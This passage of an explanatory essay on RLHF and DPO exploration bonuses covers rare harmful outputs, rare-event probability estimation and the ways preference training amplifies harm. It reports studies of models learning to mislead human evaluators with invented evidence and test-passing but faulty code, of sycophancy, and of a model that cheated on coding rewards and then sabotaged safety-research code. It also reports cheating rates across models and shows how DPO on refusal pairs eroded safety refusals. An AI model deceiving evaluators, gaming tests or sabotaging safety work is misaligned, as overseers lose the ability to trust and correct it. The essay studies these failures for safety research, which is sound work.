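2. Fit a reward estimate to the judgments, and ignore its predictions in directions that the judged pairs do not cover.
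3. Draw further responses from the reference model and keep each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Request judgments on the kept responses and refit the estimate.

Coverage affects the number of samples required but not the number of judgments. The final policy also takes a lot of compute to use, because it rejects most of the responses it draws from the reference model. With a coverage coefficient of a million, a single response can take on the order of a million draws.

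Online DPO, XPO and similar methods, including those with exploration bonuses, explore only by sampling from policies that training can select. Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee both a modest number of judgments and a manageable running time, even if the running time is allowed to grow with exp(1/β). The proof assumes a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time, even for randomized algorithms.

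In the construction, each response corresponds to a clause in a logical formula, and the policy's weights correspond to an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. Almost every policy gives one uninformative response nearly all the time, and finding one that doesn't amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies many clauses. So although XPO is guaranteed to need few labels, training cannot also be guaranteed to find the required policy quickly. Xie and colleagues had left open whether it could be.

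These are worst-case results for a simple type of policy and a single prompt, so they do not show that XPO fails on real language models. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that existing models cover good answers well on many tasks, in which case the search takes a practical number of samples. A harmful response that the reference model almost never gives is harder to find. If its estimated reward is also low, there is no reason for an algorithm designed to find high-reward responses to use a million samples looking for it.

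Exploring one step at a time can help. Suppose the optimal policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the reference model does. The whole response becomes about a million times as likely, but coverage measured token by token is only 2. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm whose workload depends on this smaller number, if it can restart from partial responses and the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form. It also works with longer steps, such as the lemmas of a proof. The algorithm would not help with a response that is rare because of a single word the model almost never chooses.

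### Estimating a rate without waiting for the behavior

Developers who want to know how rare a behavior is don't need a policy that produces it often. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways of estimating probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. The tests used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and English words in random order. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most likely next token.

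Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs established the true token probabilities. Target tokens were then chosen from those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. That many ordinary samples would include a one-in-a-million token about 6% of the time.

The most accurate methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and then applied importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Angell and colleagues used. One method multiplied the probability of each input by exp(score/T), where the score measures how strongly the model favors the target. As Wu and Hilton note, the resulting distribution maximizes the average score minus T times the KL divergence from the original input distribution. The optimal policy in RLHF has the same formula, with the reward in place of the score and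 β in place of T. Unlike with an exploration bonus, the researchers specify in advance which rare event to search for.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require finding an input that causes the event. Its best version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each recording into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recordings would yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts vary independently. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

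Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because finding an input can be infeasible even when estimating a probability is easy. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns its input into a scrambled code. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of how often that code occurs. A language model with a well-hidden trigger could pose a similar problem.

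A follow-up on the same models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original comparison had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice. The follow-up proposes a method that approaches the rare event in stages:

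1. Start with many activations and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
2. Discard those with low scores, copy the rest, and vary the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cutoff.
3. Repeat with a higher cutoff until the target token comes first, then multiply together the fractions that survived each stage.

If a tenth survived each stage, six stages would correspond to a probability of one in a million. The new method was less biased than activation extrapolation, which tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized, and extrapolation scored better under a severe penalty because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that tendency.

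These results all concern a single output token in very small models. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full harmful responses from much larger models, and for most requests their estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with ordinary estimates from 10,000. Needing a tenth as many samples is useful, but the reduction is much smaller than the gap between 65,536 model runs and the billion it would take, on average, to see a one-in-a-billion event.

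An older idea is to learn from a system's more frequent early failures. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of agents that drove simulated cars or controlled simulated humanoids. They used its predictions to choose test situations for the final agents, whose failures were too rare to provide much training data. A failure predictor for a language model could likewise be trained on earlier checkpoints, but it would help only if the final model's rare failures resembled the earlier, more common ones.

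An estimate of a failure's probability could also be used in training, since gradient descent can lower the estimate if it depends smoothly on the model's weights. Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling this is essentially adversarial training, because it uses inputs already found to cause the failure. With activation extrapolation, training could in principle make a failure less likely before anyone had found an example of it, but their experiments tested only the estimates.

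## What happens once a harmful response has been sampled

When an exploration bonus leads the policy to produce a rare harmful response during training, this reduces the harm only if the labeler judges the response correctly and the resulting update suppresses it. Either step can fail, and a wrong label can increase the harm by much more than a correct label would reduce it.

### Why a slightly liked response gains so much

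Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler who prefers one response to another with probability p implies a reward difference of log( p / (1 − p) ). For p = 60%, the difference is about 0.41. At the optimum, the response's odds grow by exp(difference/β), which simplifies to

( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the labeler prefers the response only 40% of the time, its odds fall by the same factor. The table assumes that all the other responses have equal rewards:

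| Starting probability | Labelers prefer it 60% of the time | Labelers prefer it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.006% | below 0.00001% |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.0017% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.018% |

A response that starts with a probability of 0.1% gains 5.4 percentage points if labelers slightly like it, but it can't lose more than 0.1 points however much they dislike it. Harmful responses can therefore become more common even when labelers dislike most of them. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's responses are harmful, and labelers slightly like 2% of these and slightly dislike the other 98%. At β = 0.1, the disliked ones almost disappear, but the liked ones increase so much that the harmful share rises to about 0.12%. At β = 1, the harmful share falls by about a third.

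Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule that training to the optimum makes a behavior more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for responses that show the behavior than for those that don't. When β is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. When β is small, a few very highly rewarded responses can make the behavior more common even if labelers dislike it on average. An optimistic bonus steers exploration toward such responses.

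Methods that replace the reference model each round can compound the gain. If SELM reached its optimum in each of three rounds, the probability of a response that labelers prefer 60% of the time would rise from one in a million to about 16%.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO makes a sampled response more likely when it wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore stops becoming more likely once the implicit rewards predict that win rate. But many experiments use a reward model that always picks the response it scores higher. If a harmful response scores even slightly above the usual answer, it wins every time, and DPO keeps making it more likely because no finite implicit reward predicts a 100% win rate.

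### How labelers come to prefer harmful responses

Labelers can reward a harmful response because they don't recognize the harm. For example, an answer might tell a user that their grandmother's unsafe way of canning beans was right. If 30% of labelers know about botulism and always reject the answer, while the rest find it charming and prefer it 90% of the time, it wins 63% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, its odds then grow about 200-fold. About 44% of labelers would have to recognize the danger before the answer stopped becoming more likely.

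Training can also make errors harder to recognize. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on two tasks with known correct answers. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other to general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

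They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
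| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests, so they couldn't easily find its errors.

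When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less. The flawed reward is therefore the most likely cause. The experiment used no exploration bonus, so a policy can learn to mislead people from ordinary sampling. It also used reinforcement learning on single outputs, so the percentages don't translate directly into preference labels for DPO.

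Later work found a similar pattern in other settings. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

The grandmother answer is sycophantic because it agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor such answers. For each question containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples then made the policy agree more often on those questions and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because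 the researchers told the model to agree or disagree, the 64 agreeing responses may be more persuasive than the ones it would produce without that instruction.

People's preferences can also be weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the response they had rejected. This suggests that many preference labels don't reflect a settled view of which response is better, though 91% isn't an error rate for ordinary labeling, where nobody swaps the responses.

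Language models can also be swayed. Wu tested 15 of them as judges, and nine almost always objected when told they had chosen the response they had rejected. But when a user openly pressed them to change their choice, the median model did so 91% of the time.

Random labeling mistakes are less dangerous than shared ones because they move every preference towards 50% without reversing it. A shared blind spot, such as not knowing about botulism, can turn a disliked response into a liked one. If a tenth of labels flip at random, a response that should win 60% of comparisons wins 58%, and its gain at β = 0.1 drops from a factor of 58 to about 25. The bleach answer would win 12% of comparisons against the soak instead of 2%, still few enough for it to vanish.

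Standard checks may miss both kinds of error. Wu flipped 10% of a reward model's training labels, and its accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping 30% at random left accuracy above 61% in the smaller of two models, but flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward signal in both. Judges were also easiest to sway on close calls.

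### When a correct label makes refusals rarer

Training on a correctly labeled pair can still make the preferred response less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so training can widen that gap while lowering both. The probability they lose goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

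Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its hidden state and that token's vector. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1, −1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Training moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between the "No" and "Never" vectors, which is (0, 1). The first number, which distinguishes the two negative answers from the positive one, cancels out. A move of two units leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 2 and raises "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities started at 60%, 35% and 5%, they become about 59%, 5% and 36%. The model now clearly prefers "No" to "Never", but the probability that "Never" lost has gone to "Yes".

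Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

They then tested whether this could undo safety training:

1. Take Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuse most unsafe requests.
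2. Sample two responses from the model to each request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts.
3. Prefer refusals to other responses, and use PairRM to choose between two of the same kind.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Whenever a refusal was paired with a harmful response, the refusal was labeled as preferred, so bad labels can't explain the drop. But on more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and learning to prefer one refusal to another made the models more likely to comply.

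Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would do this. They add up the hidden states over each response's tokens, which gives a vector S₊ for the preferred response and S₋ for the rejected one. The score is

S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊,

and a higher score predicts more displacement. When they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, refusals no longer fell. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful response tended to have low scores.

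The rarity of harmful responses is a good argument for exploration. If a model gives a harmful answer to an unsafe request once in a million responses, nearly every pair will contain two refusals. A bonus that made the harmful answer more frequent would create more pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, from which a model can safely learn to refuse.

It's less clear that displacement could bring out a very rare behavior. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of Llama's responses were already something other than refusals, so compliance wasn't rare to begin with. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that in a smaller model, displaced probability moved to responses the model was already confident in, while unlikely responses became even less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) instead reports a shift towards responses outside the training distribution. Where the probability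 goes probably depends on the model and the preference pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies changes to the loss that would prevent displacement.

### Whether an exploration bonus adds to displacement

The reference model typically refuses unsafe requests. The bonuses in SELM, VPO and XPO lower the probability of typical responses, so they should add to displacement. Razin and colleagues also found that adding a loss term that raises the probability of preferred responses prevented the fall in refusals. An exploration bonus acts in roughly the opposite direction to this term.

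Applying the bonus only to rejected responses, as GEB does, isn't clearly safer. When both responses are refusals, the bonus further lowers the probability of the rejected one.

The bonus may add only a small effect. A DPO label starts with a strength of β/2. SELM's bonus weight was 0.001 on Zephyr, so a label would start 50 times as strong as the bonus at β = 0.1 and five times as strong at β = 0.01. XPO's bonus was weaker still. But a label's upward push on the preferred response and downward push on the rejected one largely cancel for responses outside the pair, while the bonus keeps pushing probability away from typical responses. The main experiments on these methods didn't compare refusals after training with and without a bonus, which would settle the question.

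Zhang and colleagues make the opposite claim about SELM: that its bonus reduces DPO's "indiscriminate" favoring of unseen responses. Zhang and colleagues start from the identity

average implicit reward of the reference model's responses = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right side is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. They conclude that DPO moves probability from the reference model's responses to unseen ones.

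But the average falls whichever way the policy moves. In the wine example, a policy could raise the soak answer from 70% to 90% by taking probability from the salt answer. The average log-probability it assigns to the reference model's responses would fall by 0.16, even though it wouldn't favor any new response. If a policy instead raised the bleach answer from 0.1% to 10% by taking probability from all the others, the average would fall by only 0.10. The identity therefore can't show whether a policy favors unseen responses.

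SELM's bonus also lowers this average. By the measure Zhang and colleagues use to criticize DPO, SELM should favor unseen responses more. SELM can still learn to tell good unfamiliar responses from bad ones, but it learns this from the labels.

### Exploration can find flaws in the reward

An optimistic method searches for responses whose reward could be high, and some of these will have high estimates only because the estimates are wrong. If the labeler makes the same mistake, training can exploit the flaw that exploration found.

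A wider search tends to find larger errors in the reward model. Suppose the model's errors on unfamiliar responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error in a response's favor will average about 2.5 among 100 responses and 3.9 among 10,000. This growth is slow, but real reward models may have a few very large errors that a wider search is much more likely to find. With β = 0.1, an error of 1 in a response's favor multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

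Overoptimization occurs when training keeps improving its own objective while the responses stop improving or get worse. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) attribute it to treating an uncertain reward estimate as exact. They also warn that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide to when to stop training.

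The flawed reward model's own scores are also an unreliable guide to response quality. Wu trained reward models on corrupted labels and used them to choose the best of up to 64 responses. With half of the labels flipped, the corrupted model's scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, but a reward model trained on clean labels scored the chosen responses no better than random ones.

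Zhang and colleagues chose SELM's bonus weight by the average score that an external reward model gave to held-out responses. If that reward model shares the labeler's flaws, this way of tuning the bonus can select the weight that exploits them best. AlpacaEval used a different judge, GPT-4, so exploiting the reward model is unlikely to explain all of SELM's gains there. But both judges could still give higher scores to some of the same kinds of answers, such as confident ones.

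In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. They had first given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment is better evidence of what can follow once a policy finds a cheat than of how readily it finds one. An exploration bonus could help a policy find cheats, but the experiment didn't test one.

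Cheating of this kind is still common in some released models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate depends heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

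Neither test can show whether exploration bonuses contributed, but the results do show that cheating on rewards is often common enough to find without a better search method. At a rate of 50%, two ordinary samples include at least one example three quarters of the time, so labelers who could recognize it would have many chances to reject it.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Stronger labelers for unfamiliar responses.** Wen and colleagues' results with accurate rewards suggest that better labels would help most, but expert judgments without a time limit are too expensive for large-scale training. Even the evaluators who were often misled earned up to $9 per program, and experts would charge more. At $9 per program, judging both programs in each of 60,000 pairs would cost about $1.1 million. Judging only the least familiar 1% of pairs would cost about $11,000.

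Reducing expert review depends on recognizing which responses need it. Disagreement among reward models is a better signal than novelty, because random text is unfamiliar but easy to judge, and the grandmother answer may look like thousands of friendly cooking tips. However, disagreement fails as a signal when all the reward models make the same mistake.

A developer could train one model with a bonus, collect its labeled responses, and use them to train a second model without a bonus. Only the second model would be deployed, and it would avoid whatever changes the bonus made to responses that no labeler saw. The developer could also use a much stronger bonus, since the first model wouldn't need to be pleasant or safe to use.

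This requires two training runs and gives up some of the benefit of online training, because the second model learns from responses it didn't produce. A final online stage without a bonus could recover some of that benefit. But separating the models doesn't correct wrong labels. If labelers liked the bean recipe, the second model would still learn to recommend it, because it trains on the same data.

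One option is to collect data optimistically and then train the final model pessimistically. Exploration needs optimistic estimates of uncertain responses, but a released model is safer with pessimistic ones. VPO can already switch between the two by changing the sign of its bonus. With the pessimistic sign, the bonus can work much like the term that prevented the fall in refusals.

Barla and colleagues propose another pessimistic method, called PEPO. It splits the preference data into equal parts, trains a small add-on to the same language model on each part, and gives each response the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to it. It then rescales these values so that they add up to one. In this invented example, I leave out a correction that the method applies to each model on each prompt:

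| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a pressure canner | 90% | 92% | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| Your grandmother was right | 2% | 1% | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| Anything else | 8% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Averaging the models would give the falsehood a probability of 14%, but PEPO gives it less than 2%. A few bad labels in one part of the data therefore do little damage. If most labelers like the falsehood, though, all three models will learn to favor it, and taking the lowest probability won't help.

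Pessimism can also discard a good response that exploration found. If all the labels favoring the peroxide answer end up in one part of the data, the models trained on the other two parts will keep its probability low. A good response therefore needs enough favorable labels for some to land in every part.

PEPO is also slower to use. It draws a response from one of the models and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. In the example, the lowest probabilities add up to 61%, so an answer takes about 1.6 draws on average. If they added up to 1%, it would take about 100. A version that needs less computation combines the models token by token. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently did better than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but they designed it for a fixed data set and did not test it on data from an exploration bonus.

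Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a known bad behavior more common. The change subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every response that shows the behavior. The penalty is β times the log of the factor by which training would otherwise increase the behavior's odds.

In the earlier example, harmful responses would grow from 0.1% to about 0.12% of the total, so a penalty of about 0.016 would keep them at 0.1%. But the share of those harmful responses that labelers like would still rise from 2% before training to more than 98% afterwards, because training would replace harms that labelers recognize with harms that they don't.

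The penalty also needs a detector for the behavior, and training may teach the policy to exploit the detector's mistakes. False alarms are another problem when the harm is very rare. If one in a million responses is harmful and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful response. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy from sampling a harmful response would also prevent labelers from seeing it.

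A developer can sample harmful text without showing it to users. An agent can do damage as soon as it acts, so exploration with the bookkeeping assistant would need a copy of the shop's accounts. The copy has to behave enough like the real accounts that the agent makes the same mistakes it would make on them.
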